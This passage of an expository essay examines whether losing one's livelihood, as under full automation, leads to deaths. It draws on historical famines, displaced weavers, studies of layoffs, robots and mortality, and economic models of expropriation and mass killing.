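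Bengal is therefore weaker evidence than people often suppose that a famine can happen where there is plenty of food, but it is better evidence about who dies. Nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, although the harvest had failed worst in the west, and Ó Gráda found that districts with larger crop losses did not have systematically larger rises in mortality. Peasants who had lost part of a crop could still eat the rest, while labourers without a crop had to buy rice at several times its old price. Scholars still disagree about the food supply. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* says that later work has largely confirmed Sen's view, whereas the economist Saumik Paul, writing about land sales during the famine, treats the 1942 harvest failure as fact.

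### Bangladesh in 1974

The Bangladesh famine fits Sen's theory better. The Brahmaputra river flooded repeatedly between late June and September 1974, and the price of rice rose by 78% on average from July to October. Yet the country had 15.9 ounces of grain per person per day that year, 4% more than in 1973. The three districts that researchers classed as famine districts had larger harvests than the year before. The coastal district of Patuakhali lost a third of its output but needed much less relief than they did.

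| District | Change in rice harvest, 1973–74 | Change in rice a day's wage could buy, June–October 1974 | Share of people fed at relief kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangpur | +17% | −58% | 17% |
| Mymensingh | +22% | −70% | 12% |
| Sylhet | +10% | −58% | 8% |
| Patuakhali | −33% | −40% | 4% |

Labourers also lost days of work. In one village that researchers studied, people normally worked a total of about 4,800 days on the crops in each of the two busiest months, between June and August, and about 500 in the slackest, from September to October. The floods came in the busy season, washing away part of the summer crop and damaging the main crop, which would not have been ready until November at the earliest. Farm workers therefore lost pay months before the damage to the main crop reduced the country's food supply.

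Landless people and those with tiny plots suffered most. Families with less than half an acre were 165 times as likely to go to a relief kitchen as those with five acres or more. In a sample of villages, 88 of every 1,000 people in wage labourers' families died between August and October, compared with 38 of every 1,000 in farming families.

Nobody knows how many people died. Government figures ranged from 26,000 to 37,000, according to *1974 famine in Bangladesh*, an opinion article on a Bangladeshi news site. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated about a million extra deaths from August 1974 to January 1975 and another half a million over the following year. Another group of researchers believed that 80,000 to 100,000 people had died within two or three months in Rangpur alone, more than twice the government's highest figure for the whole country.

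Critics dispute Sen's harvest figures here too. Elahi calls them guesswork, because Bangladesh had no central statistics office when it became independent in 1971, and notes that Sen's base year was that same chaotic year. But the choice of base year doesn't affect the comparison between 1974 and 1973, and the fall in what wages could buy comes from separate data on prices and pay. Sen himself shows that 1974 changes from an unusually good year to a poor one if the main crop harvested after the famine is counted instead of the one harvested before it. Traders who expected that loss had a reason to hold on to their rice. Prices had also been climbing steeply since January, before any flood, and *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) attributes the period's explosive inflation to an excessive money supply.

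At one point, government and private kitchens were feeding 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. But the government was short of grain, partly because the United States had threatened to stop food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba. Grain imports in September and October were less than a fifth of what they had been a year earlier. By the time Bangladesh agreed and American food began to arrive again, the worst of the famine was largely over.

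These famines give some idea of how far real wages have to fall before people who live close to subsistence start to die. The amount of rice a day's work could buy fell by 76% in Birbhum, and by 56% in Bangladesh between December 1973 and October 1974. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, wages fall by about 64% and never recover. In Birbhum, most of the loss was regained within seven months, and in Bangladesh farm work picked up again in November. The Bangladeshi relief kitchens opened in September and closed at the end of November, when a day's wage still bought only about three-fifths of the rice it had bought a year earlier. After a permanent collapse in wages, people would need similar relief for the rest of their lives. But a fully automated world could probably grow or buy food far more easily than Bangladesh could in 1974.

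### Governments and famine

Alex de Waal, who has studied African famines since the 1980s, thinks that explanations based on markets put too little blame on the powerful. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), he treats starvation as something people do to one another, usually in war, by blocking food supplies, destroying crops or refusing to let relief through. He had earlier criticized Sen on different grounds, after fieldwork on the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, in western Sudan. Many families there chose to go hungry to keep their animals and seed, and he concluded that disease, not starvation itself, caused most of the deaths.

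The famines in Bengal and Bangladesh fall between Sen's account and de Waal's. British ministers did not set out to starve labourers in Bengal, nor did American officials set out to starve Bangladeshis, but both cared more about other aims. Economic exclusion could kill large numbers of people only if somebody with enough food or money made the same kind of decision not to provide it.

Sen claims that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it can lose the next election. Ó Gráda cites research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess showing that Indian states with higher newspaper circulation and more competitive elections responded more generously to disasters. In Bengal, wartime censorship delayed news of the cyclone, and the Calcutta *Statesman* repeated the official line for months before publishing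 photographs of the famine in August 1943. The province had elected ministers, but the cabinet in London, which Bengalis could not vote out, made the decision about ships.

Several cases are harder to reconcile with Sen's claim that major famines don't happen in functioning democracies. Bangladesh held a parliamentary election in 1973, the year before its famine. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed huge numbers of people in the south during a civil war. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had elected governments when food crises killed people, though far fewer. Sen's defenders reply that these countries were not fully functioning democracies or that the smaller crises were not major famines. The first reply has some force for Sudan, because the southern Sudanese were at war with the government that was supposed to answer to them. But the claim could never be proved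 wrong if every country that had a famine were ruled out as a functioning democracy.

Even a successful democracy may overlook slower deaths. Sen stressed that India avoided major famines after independence while tolerating widespread chronic hunger. A sudden collapse in wages would be as visible as a famine, but a decline over 20 years, mostly among people with little political influence, might attract much less attention.

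### The handloom weavers of Britain

Cotton weavers suffered a longer-lasting loss. In the 1780s, spinning machines began to produce far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so weavers' earnings rose. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the high wages of this "golden age" made even a fairly crude power loom worth developing, and that power looms then made the weavers' skill much less valuable.

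Handloom workers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, according to The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers*. Family earnings in two Lancashire towns halved in the five years from 1814. Factories could not absorb the weavers because power looms needed relatively few workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, write that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

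Machines can't have caused all of the early decline in handloom weavers' earnings. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars brought a slump and many discharged soldiers looking for work. Food prices also fell after the wars, so the amount of bread weavers could buy fell less than their pay. The power loom mainly affected their earnings later, by stopping them from recovering.

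Parliament refused the weavers' requests for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s. In England they could apply for poor relief, which each parish owed to its own destitute residents. A weaver who had moved from elsewhere, as many Irish families had, might be sent back instead of helped. After 1834 the central authorities tried to stop parishes from giving money to able-bodied people outside the workhouse, but many northern towns kept doing so. Scottish law gave the able-bodied unemployed no right to relief, so weavers there depended on charity when trade collapsed.

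By 1850, about 40,000 handloom weavers remained in the British cotton industry. Their number had fallen as some found other work, others grew old at the loom, and fewer young people took up the trade. Hunger and disease must have shortened some lives, but England had no national register of deaths until 1837, after most of the fall in earnings. The weavers' history shows that a large group of workers can permanently lose most of its earning power without a visible wave of deaths. Poor relief helped the weavers, and the economy still needed human labour in mines, in factories and on building sites.

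### The weavers of India

Indian weavers had fewer protections. Bengal's cotton industry dominated world markets in the mid-eighteenth century, but British machine-made cloth later took most of its exports and much of its home market. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that the governor-general of India had reported in 1834–35 that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India". People have often cited the line as proof that the power loom caused mass death.

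The quotation is weak evidence for that claim. Lord William Bentinck was governor-general until March 1835, but Marx cited no document, and the remark about bones does not seem to appear in Bentinck's known papers. The sentence Marx placed before it, about misery with hardly a parallel in the history of commerce, resembles a passage in a minute Bentinck wrote in 1829. That passage describes the suffering a commercial revolution had caused in India but does not mention bones. Someone may have added the sentence about bones later. Even if Bentinck wrote it, he gave no number of deaths, place or period that anyone could check.

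John Bowring, a member of Parliament, gave better contemporary testimony that some weavers starved. He told the House of Commons in 1835 that many Indian weavers had died of hunger and that most of the others had moved into different work, mainly farming. He supported free trade and accepted the disaster as a consequence of progress, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But he did not give a count either. India had no reliable registration of deaths at the time, and drought and epidemics killed so many people that historians cannot isolate the effect of imported cloth. Hand weaving also survived on a large scale into the twentieth century, partly because weavers could buy cheap machine-spun yarn.

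The move into farming may have delayed some of the harm. A weaver who became a landless labourer had work again, but landless labourers were among the hardest hit in the famines in Bengal in 1943 and Bangladesh in 1974. His family might have survived the loss of its trade but died in a famine decades later, and nobody would have connected their deaths with the power loom. Under full automation, a displaced worker could not count on finding even work as insecure as farm labour.

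## Does losing a livelihood raise death rates today?

People who lose their jobs usually become more likely to die, and the increase can last for decades. In rich countries, the extra deaths that stand out are from suicide, drugs, alcohol, accidents, violence and heart disease, and few appear to come from lack of food or shelter. Yet the overall death rate in the United States fell during the Great Recession. The best evidence that money itself keeps people alive comes from poor countries, where cash payments have sharply reduced deaths among young children.

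### Robots and deaths in American counties

Nobody could count the deaths among displaced weavers, but modern death certificates let researchers do so for workers who compete with robots. In *Death by Robots?* (2022), O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. A county that made cars therefore counted as more exposed than one that made clothes, regardless of what its own managers decided about robots. Simply comparing places with many and few robots would have been misleading, because a struggling factory town might automate and also have a sicker population for other reasons.

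Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and four more per 100,000 women of that age, according to Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Around 540 of every 100,000 American men that age died each year at the time, so the increase for men was about 1.5%. Deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease rose, though the pattern differed by age and sex. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, an earlier brief on the same research by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, calculated that automation could account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period.

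The same increase in robots came with fewer deaths from suicide and overdose among middle-aged men in states with generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans. The increase in deaths was larger in states with low minimum wages or laws that weaken unions. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, since states with generous benefits differ in many other ways. The role of opioids is even less clear, because the early version of the study found that automation raised overdose deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, while the published version suggested the opposite.

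Competition from imports had similar effects. In 2000, Congress made permanent the low tariffs on Chinese goods that it previously had to renew every year. If Congress had ever refused, tariffs would have risen much more for some industries than for others. The industries facing the largest increases therefore lost the most protection when the low tariffs became permanent. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) found that suicides and overdoses rose more in counties that depended on those industries, especially among white people.

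Other changes were also killing working-age Americans in these years. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) lists lost factory jobs and automation among the possible explanations, alongside opioid overprescription, the spread of fentanyl and rising obesity. Lost work and cheap drugs may well have been deadlier together than either would have been alone.

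### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Studies of counties can't show whether the people who died were the ones who had lost work. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed individual men in Pennsylvania. They used earnings records to find men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, then identified those who left between 1980 and 1986 while the firm's workforce was shrinking by at least 30%. Layoffs on that scale have little to do with any one worker's health, so this reduces the risk of blaming job loss for illness that came before it. They also left out anyone who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who died while still employed would otherwise look as if he had lost his job.

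Death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10 to 15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Yet most of the men survived for decades. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 laid-off men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 others.

The men's earnings fell by around 40% at first and were still about 15% lower 11 years later. Men with larger losses tended to have larger increases in mortality, and Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that lower average earnings could explain 50 to 75% of the long-run effect on mortality. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little or no increase in mortality. They had fewer years of wages to lose, and many could soon draw a pension and use Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

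Pennsylvania's steel towns were in a severe recession, so these numbers may be higher than for a typical layoff. But an April 2026 study of more than 7,200 American workers also found that the risk of dying before 65 was 23% higher for people laid off once and about 30% higher for those laid off more than once, according to Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news*. This comparison is less reliable, because people in poor health may be more likely to lose their jobs.

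Finland offers a test of whether job loss raises death rates even with universal health care and generous benefits. Its unemployment rate rose to almost 20% in the early 1990s. *The Long-term Effects of Finland’s Recession of the 1990s on Mortality*, from the Finnish economic research institute ETLA, reports that workers who lost their jobs in closures and mass layoffs had a 10 to 20% higher risk of death, and that the effect was still visible 30 years later. Pekka Martikainen and colleagues had earlier found lower mortality among people from closed or heavily downsized workplaces than among people from stable ones, according to *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises*. Their study covered a much shorter period, which may explain part of the disagreement.

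A man's job loss can also shorten his wife's life. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues) found 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 men laid off in Finland, and 40% of these deaths were among their wives. Women's job losses had no comparable effect.

The same difference between men and women appears in Brazil. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) used linked employment, hospital and death records for the whole country to compare workers who lost formal jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. Men who lost their jobs had 23% higher mortality over the following eight years. Women's mortality did not rise measurably, although their labour income fell by as much as 39%, slightly more than men's. A large loss of income was therefore not enough by itself to cause many deaths, at least in a country with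 free public health care.

### Where job losses or robots did less harm

*Lives Versus Livelihoods*, by Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, estimates that the Great Recession reduced the age-adjusted death rate in the United States by 2.3% for at least ten years, even though it put many people out of work. The reduction was mostly among people with no more than a high school education. The estimate comes from comparing parts of the country that the recession hit more and less severely.

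This result is compatible with higher mortality among people who lose their jobs. About three-quarters of the reduction in deaths was among the elderly, few of whom had a job to lose. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to cleaner air from reduced production and traffic. Sullivan and von Wachter note that an ordinary worker in a recession may gain some free time without losing much lifetime income, while a displaced worker loses a lot of income for many years. A recession can therefore cause some deaths among the unemployed while preventing more deaths among other people.

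Robots can also make work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, in *Industrial Robots, Workers Safety and Health*, found that a large increase in exposure to robots (one standard deviation) prevented about 1.2 injuries a year per 100 American workers, though deaths related to drugs and alcohol rose in the same areas. In Germany, where robots had little effect on people's jobs and pay, the same paper found fewer disabilities and no clear harm to mental health. A study of 18 European countries, discussed by the think tank ITIF (2025), also found fewer workplace injuries in industries that adopted more robots.

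Norway's results are less reassuring. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, followed nearly 800,000 people who had jobs in 2003. Those in markedly more routine occupations, which are easier to automate or move abroad, were more likely to have died by 2019 (6.7% more likely for men and 5.5% for women), after allowing for age, education and family situation. Comparisons between brothers gave a similar estimate. But the study measured the kind of work people did, not whether machines replaced them, and routine work may be unhealthy in other ways.

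Two recent studies find that robots also affect the health of people who keep working, though neither measured deaths. *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) used import records to identify the year Norwegian manufacturers bought their first robot. Workers who stayed took about 1.7 more days of sick leave a year, and those with routine manual jobs took about five more. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) found that a comparably large increase in a city's robots reduced, by about two percentage points, the share of factory workers who said their health had not worsened. The effect on chronic illness was only about half a point, and health insurance reduced the harm.

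### The deaths after communism

The fall of communism caused a far larger economic shock than robots or imports have. In Russia, factories stopped paying wages for months, inflation wiped out savings and the state sold off much of the economy. Men's life expectancy at birth dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) blamed rapid mass privatisation for part of the rise in deaths in post-communist countries. They compared death rates among working-age men in these countries from 1989 to 2002, and found that mass privatisation programmes were associated with an increase of about 13%. They argued that the programmes destroyed jobs along with the health care and other services that Soviet firms had provided. They found no clear increase in countries where many people belonged to churches, unions or other organisations.

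John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) replied that the result depended on questionable choices. It disappeared when they recalculated which countries had mass privatisation, allowed a short delay before policies affected deaths, or accounted for each country's existing trend. They also found no sign that mortality rose more in Russian regions with more privatisation. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) later found support for the original theory in Russian towns dominated by one industry. They asked residents about the deaths of their relatives and found that working-age men's mortality was about 13% higher in towns that privatised quickly than in those that privatised slowly. Their method avoids comparing whole countries, but the towns could still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

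Alcohol is the main rival explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign had cut deaths in the late 1980s, and Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) found that mortality later rose most in the regions where the campaign had saved the most lives. They concluded that the end of the campaign accounted for a large share of the rise in deaths. David Zaridze and colleagues (2009) interviewed the families of nearly 50,000 people who had died in three Siberian cities, and attributed more than half of deaths at ages 15 to 54 to alcohol. Poverty and despair may have led some of these people to drink, so the two explanations overlap.

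Unemployment alone can't explain the difference in death rates between countries. Poland's unemployment rate reached about 16% in the early 1990s, well above Russia's, yet Polish life expectancy was rising by then. Russians suffered more from unpaid wages than from open unemployment. Millions of them lost most of their income, but there was no mass famine, partly because many grew potatoes and vegetables on family plots.

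### Which deaths come from deprivation?

Someone who becomes depressed after a layoff and kills himself has died because he lost his livelihood, but his death does not count as death from economic exclusion if he had plenty to eat. Many of the deaths in these studies are of this kind. In the Finnish study (ETLA, 2025), the effects were largest for alcohol, suicide, accidents and violence, and smaller for heart disease, infections and cancer. In Brazil, accidents and assaults accounted for about half of the increase in deaths among men.

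Deaths from heart disease and infections are harder to classify. Stress can damage the heart of someone who has enough to eat, but someone who stops buying blood pressure tablets because they can't afford them lacks basic care, which is part of subsistence. Death certificates record the heart attack but not whether the person could afford the tablets. Some American deaths after layoffs are probably due to a lack of basic care, since losing a job in the US can also mean losing health insurance.

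Unemployment benefits can also prevent some of the suicides. Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, tracked American counties every quarter from 1995 to 2010. Suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose by 6% in the quarter after a mass layoff, and an extra $100 in a state's maximum weekly benefit offset more than 25% of that rise. Overdose deaths showed no clear change, perhaps because addiction takes longer to develop. In Brazil, unemployment insurance reduced hospital stays for accidents and violence among older men, but had little effect on stays for illness. Money appears to prevent some deaths unrelated to hunger, while others may result from losing the routine, status or company that a job provides.

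### Does income without work keep people alive?

Cash transfers test more directly whether money can keep people alive. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2025) later collected records of more than 100,000 births in the area. Deaths in the first year of life fell by 48%, and deaths before age five by 45%. The benefit was greatest when the money arrived around the time of a birth, partly because mothers could rest more and pay for hospital care. Death rates largely returned to previous levels after the payments ended.

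Large government programmes also seem to save lives, though they rarely choose recipients at random. Aaron Richterman and colleagues (2023) used surveys covering about seven million people in 37 low- and middle-income countries. In countries that introduced cash transfers, the risk of death fell by about 20% for women and 8% for children under five, compared with countries without them. The effect on men was unclear.

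The clearest evidence linking deprivation to deaths comes from Brazil's Bolsa Família programme, which pays poor families. Davide Rasella and colleagues (2013) compared towns over time and found that high coverage reduced deaths among children under five by 17%. Deaths from malnutrition fell by 65% and those from diarrhoea by 53%, as one would expect if the money bought food and better living conditions. Families had to take their children to clinics to receive the money, so some of the improvement may have come from the visits.

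In rich countries, extra money has much less effect on survival. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) compared Swedish lottery players who won large prizes with those who won small ones and found no clear effect of wealth on how long adults lived. An earlier Swedish study by Mikael Lindahl suggested that winning improved health. Almost everyone in Sweden already has food, shelter and medical care, so neither study shows what would happen to people who lost them.

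The recipients in Kenya and Brazil mostly still worked or farmed, so the transfers added to their income instead of replacing it. Pensioners are a better example of people who live without wages. In 1996, Russia failed to pay millions of pensions on time. Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter (2004) found that affected pensioners ate less and bought less medicine, and that the men were more likely to die over the next two years. Where pensions are paid reliably, pensioners routinely live for decades without a wage.

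### Why the numbers can't be scaled up

Scaling these effects up to an entire population without earnings would give absurd results that point in opposite directions. American unemployment rose by almost five percentage points in the Great Recession, while mortality fell by 2.3%. If that relationship held up to 100% unemployment, putting everyone out of work would cut the death rate nearly in half.

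The Pennsylvania data give the opposite answer. Before the layoffs, men who earned 10% more had death rates roughly 5% lower. As a formula, mortality is proportional to

earnings^(−0.5)

The table shows what this would imply for larger losses, if the correlation were entirely causal and held at any income.

| Fall in earnings | Implied change in the death rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% higher |
| 64%, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations | 67% higher |
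| 99% | 10 times as high |
| 100% | infinite |

If the last row were right, every retired person would die immediately. The formula fails there because it leaves out pensions, savings and everything else people can live on. Researchers fitted it to men with steady jobs and ordinary wages, so we can't use it to work out how low pay must fall before hardship becomes starvation.

The people in these studies also lived among others who still had jobs. Most displaced men in Pennsylvania eventually found other work, and their neighbours' wages paid for much of the public support they received. Under full automation there might be no other jobs, and relatives would lose their wages at the same time. But benefits could be much more generous than today's. None of the studies of robots, imports or layoffs varies these conditions enough to measure their effect.

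Losing status might do less harm if everyone lost it together. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy in regions where unemployment was higher. Suicides might therefore rise by less than the layoff studies imply. Hunger does not become less harmful when it is shared, because it is harder to borrow food from hungry neighbours.

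## How does it differ from mass killing and expropriation?

Mass killers want their victims dead, and people who expropriate others want their property. People can die from economic exclusion without anyone wanting either. The people with money and power may gain nothing from these deaths, but the deaths can still happen if they don't help. The motive for killing can even be missing for the same reason that help is missing. In an influential economic model of mass killing, rulers kill people who have a claim on public money, so they have no reason to kill or feed people who have no such claim.

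| | Economic exclusion | Expropriation | Mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody attacks or robs the victims, and those who could help them do not | A government or armed group | Usually a government or its militias |
| Is death intended? | No | Usually not, though the takers may foresee it | Yes |
| What the powerful gain | At most, the money they save by not helping | Land, money or businesses | The victims' property and their share of public revenue, or the end of a rival |
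| Value of victims' labour | Less than the cost of subsistence | May be high, since former owners can still work | Lost, which is a reason not to kill |
| Speed | Months to decades | Days to years, with deaths depending on what else people can live on | Days to years |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes, until people die | Often, by returning property or paying for it | No |
| What stops it | Income, food or land for the victims | Courts, resistance or a change of government | Outside force, defeat of the killers or escape |

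Expropriation often kills nobody. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled tens of thousands of Asians from Uganda and seized their businesses. Nearly all of them survived, because Britain, Canada and other countries let them in and they could work there. In the 1990s a later government gave many of the properties back. But when Soviet officials seized grain from peasants in 1932 and 1933, they took most of what those families had to live on, and millions died. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin wanted Ukrainian peasants to die, so some describe the famine as the result of a ruthless seizure of food and others as mass killing.

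People can starve through either mass killing or exclusion. An army that surrounds a city to starve its inhabitants is committing mass killing. But mass killing requires orders, weapons and people willing to use them, whereas exclusion can continue without anyone organising it. Exclusion is usually slower, which gives others more time to help, but there is no commander whose arrest or defeat would end it.

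### Needing people or wanting them gone

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) described two ways one group can prosper at another's expense. In both, the stronger group benefits from keeping the weaker one away from productive resources such as land. Wright calls the relationship exploitation if the stronger group also profits from the weaker group's work, and nonexploitative economic oppression if it doesn't. A mine owner who underpays his miners exploits them, and he would be ruined if they all died. A rancher who drives a village off its pasture doesn't need the villagers' work and would gain if they vanished.

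Exploited people have some power because their exploiters need their work. They always control how hard they work, so their employers have to pay for supervision or win their cooperation. Wright expects exploiters to use propaganda to convince workers that the system is fair, while oppressors who don't need anyone's work only have to calm the consciences of their own side. He notes that nineteenth-century Americans had a saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and that nobody says this about workers.

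His main example compares South Africa with North America. White settlers took the land in both places, but in South Africa they depended on Africans as tenant farmers and farm labourers, and later as miners. In North America they did not rely on Native Americans' labour, so genocide was an option when Native people resisted.

The historian Patrick Wolfe explains in *The Settler Complex* (2013) how settlers stopped relying on local labour. They usually began by trying to make Native people work for them, and in a few industries, such as Andean mining and Australian cattle farming, they continued. Elsewhere they soon gave up. Native people could escape to friends nearby, and European diseases killed many of them. It was also unwise for settlers to depend on people whose land they were trying to take. So they brought in other workers, usually coerced ones such as slaves, convicts and indentured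 labourers.

Wolfe stresses that the same people could be "unsuitable" for work in their homeland and valuable elsewhere. The founder of New Orleans wanted to exchange local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Native people could not run home from an island, and that the Africans would be too afraid of the Native people around New Orleans to flee. Colonists in Fiji replaced Fijians with workers from South Asia, while planters in Queensland imported Fijians so as not to rely on Aboriginal people. Native workers lost their value to the settlers because the settlers had a more convenient substitute, much as human workers might lose theirs if machines became cheap enough.

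The United States government drove some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws off their land, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people in to grow cotton. The value of their labour protected enslaved people from extermination. Wolfe writes that slaveholders kept them alive "carefully—albeit not kindly", and the enslaved population kept growing after imports ended in 1808.

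The bounties Massachusetts paid in the 1740s give a crude idea of how little a colony could value captives. It offered £100 for the scalp of a man or boy aged 12 or over and £105 for a male prisoner. It paid £50 for women and children, dead or alive. The extra £5 was little reason to take a prisoner, since the captor had to guard and feed him on the way back. The socialist magazine Monthly Review, following Karl Marx, takes these prices as a sign that the colony wanted genocide rather than slaves.

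The need for labour doesn't always prevent a massacre, however. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, many settlers wanted Herero workers as well as Herero land and cattle. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying the Herero partly to keep them as workers. In 1904 the army drove them into the desert anyway, and most of them died.

Full automation would end exploitation in Wright's sense, because nobody would profit from anyone else's work, but nonexploitative oppression would not necessarily replace it. A settler gained from a Native family's disappearance because the family lived on land he wanted. The owner of a robot factory would gain from the death of a jobless woman in a distant city only if he wanted her land or paid taxes to support her. Otherwise, he would gain from neither her work nor her death, a situation that Wright's two categories don't cover.

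### When killing pays

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models what a ruling group gains and loses by killing its rivals. Each death removes someone with a claim on public money, but also someone who works and pays taxes. In the model, mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, rulers have to share that income, labour is unproductive, and the population is split between large rival groups.

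A draft by the same economists, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), has a version of the model simple enough to work through by hand. Two groups share a country. One controls the government, and the other decides whether to rebel. If it rebels, both groups put resources into fighting, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The winner then divides up the government's revenue and decides how many of the losers to kill. Driving people out of the country counts the same as killing them, since either removes their claim.

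The winners cannot always take everything. They must give the losers at least a fraction f of an equal share, because the losers might revolt again, because the country has some commitment to democracy, or because foreign governments insist. If f is 1, everyone gets the same. If f is 0, the losers get nothing. The winners therefore receive

(1 − f × L/N) × (T × N + E)

where N is the number of people alive, L is how many of them belong to the losing group, T is the tax each person pays, and E is revenue from oil, diamonds and other sources that need little labour. The winners' own earnings after tax are the same whatever they decide, so the formula leaves them out.

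Suppose the winning group has 60 people, the losing group has 40, and f is 0.8. The table compares two invented countries with the same total revenue.

| | Resource-rich country | Country that lives by work |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from resources | 800 | 100 |
| Tax paid by each person | 2 | 9 |
| Total revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Winners' revenue if they kill nobody | 680 | 680 |
| Winners' revenue if they kill 20 people | 768 | 656 |
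| Winners' revenue if they kill all 40 | 920 | 640 |

Each loser receives 8 units of revenue in both countries. In the resource-rich country he pays only 2 in tax, so the winners would have more money if he were dead. In the other country he pays 9, so they would have less. More generally, the winners gain by killing the losers only if f is larger than the share of revenue that comes from taxing people.

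The winners may gain from a large massacre even where they would lose from a small one. If taxes brought in 700 units, resources brought in 300 and the two groups had 50 members each, the winners would lose slightly by killing 10 people but gain by killing 15 or more. The model therefore predicts either no killing or as much as the outside world will tolerate. It also implies that foreign powers could prevent a massacre entirely by credibly promising to stop it early. The winners have a stronger motive to kill when their group is larger. If they were a minority of 30 in the same country, they would have to kill 49 of the other 70 people before they gained anything.

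The most uncomfortable result is that a stronger duty to share can give the winners a financial reason to kill. If f were only 0.1 in the resource-rich country, the winners would collect 960 units with everyone alive and 920 after killing all the losers, so they would have no such reason. Raising f to 0.8 gives them one. Esteban and colleagues warn that outside pressure on a brutal government to treat a minority better could therefore provoke a massacre. They see some of this in Darfur, in western Sudan, where killings began in 2003 as the country's oil income was growing and peace agreements elsewhere in Sudan raised the prospect of elections. Estimates of the deaths range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to flee.

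In the model, if winners only take the losers' money, a later government could give it back, because the division of revenue is a kind of social contract that the next victor can replace. Killing members of the rival group permanently reduces its size, and therefore its future claims on revenue.

The same reasoning would explain why mass killing is much more common in civil wars than in wars between states. Foreigners have no claim on the winner's budget, so killing them doesn't increase anyone's share. Esteban and colleagues counted mass killing in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, and in none of the 23 wars between states. The contrast may not hold for wars of conquest. In the Second World War, Germany killed millions of civilians in Eastern Europe, where it planned to seize land for settlement. The inhabitants were in its way, much as Native Americans had been in the way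 of settlers.

### How well the model fits the evidence

In the published paper, data on countries and on individual ethnic groups confirm the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds. The group-level data can show which groups in a country become victims, as well as which countries have massacres. But mass killing is rare (the draft cites about 50 episodes since the Second World War, with 12 to 25 million deaths), and oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides their oil. The association is therefore reasonable support for the model, but it doesn't prove the motive.

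Other evidence is mixed. Several studies that Esteban and colleagues review found fewer mass killings in richer countries, as one would expect if killing productive people means losing what they would produce. But William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat found that the risk was highest at middle levels of income, not the lowest. Many studies also found that autocracies kill more than democracies. But in Esteban and colleagues' own analysis, this difference was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for earlier killings and some other differences between countries.

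A study of Rwanda suggests that survivors can gain materially even in a country of small farmers. *The Legacy of Political Mass Killings* (2013) compared villages that could receive a radio station urging people to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide with villages that could not. Where the broadcasts had led to more violence, households had higher living standards six years later, possibly because each survivor had more land. This doesn't show that the killers acted to gain land.

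Nazi Germany's treatment of its captives fits the model in one case and contradicts it in another. Of the more than three million Soviet soldiers Germany captured in 1941, about two million were dead by February 1942, many of them from hunger, cold and disease. As Germany later ran short of workers, it put prisoners to work and fed them somewhat better, and their death rate fell, though it stayed very high. But in November 1943 the SS and police shot around 42,000 Jewish forced labourers near Lublin in two days, although many of them were producing goods for the war.

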